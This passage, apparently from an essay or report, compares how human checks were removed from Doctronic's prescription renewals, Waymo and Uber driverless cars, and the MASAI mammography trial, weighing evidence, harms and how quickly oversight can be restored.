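The cases differ in what could go wrong and how quickly someone could put the human check back.

| Case | Evidence for removing the check | Serious harm | Main remaining checks | Restoring the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Small sample, reviewed by the company's physicians | Months on the wrong medicine | Limited drug list, pharmacist, sampling | The state can end the pilot at any time |
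| Waymo | Tests and simulation at first, then over 100 million driverless miles | Death within seconds | Backup systems, remote help, limited area | The DMV can suspend permits at once |
| Uber | None about reliability | Death within seconds | One safety driver | Possible, but done only after a death |
| MASAI | Randomised trial | A cancer found late | One radiologist for every scan | Needs enough radiologists |

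The strength of the evidence doesn't match the severity of the possible harm. A crash can kill within seconds, yet Waymo removed its drivers on weaker statistical evidence than the MASAI trial produced before anyone could recommend its procedure for general use. One practical reason is that a screening service can assign women at random and wait two years for the results, whereas the only ways to learn how a car performs without a driver are to remove the driver or run a simulation. Waymo reduced the risk by starting in one suburban area with wide roads and good weather.

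How quickly people notice a mistake also matters. They notice a crash at once, but an interval cancer may take two years to appear, and a patient who stays on an unsuitable drug may never find out. Utah can cancel Doctronic's agreement in a day, but that helps only if someone has noticed a problem, and a monthly sample of 5% may not reveal one for some time.

Removing a check can also make it harder to restore. If a screening service trains fewer radiologists because it needs 44% fewer readings, it won't be able to bring back the second reader quickly when a new version of the AI performs badly. Doctronic would have a similar shortage if it grew to tens of thousands of renewals a month with only enough physicians to review one in twenty. If the state then demanded full review under an agreement that allowed it to, the service would probably have to stop, and patients would be left waiting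 for their medicine.
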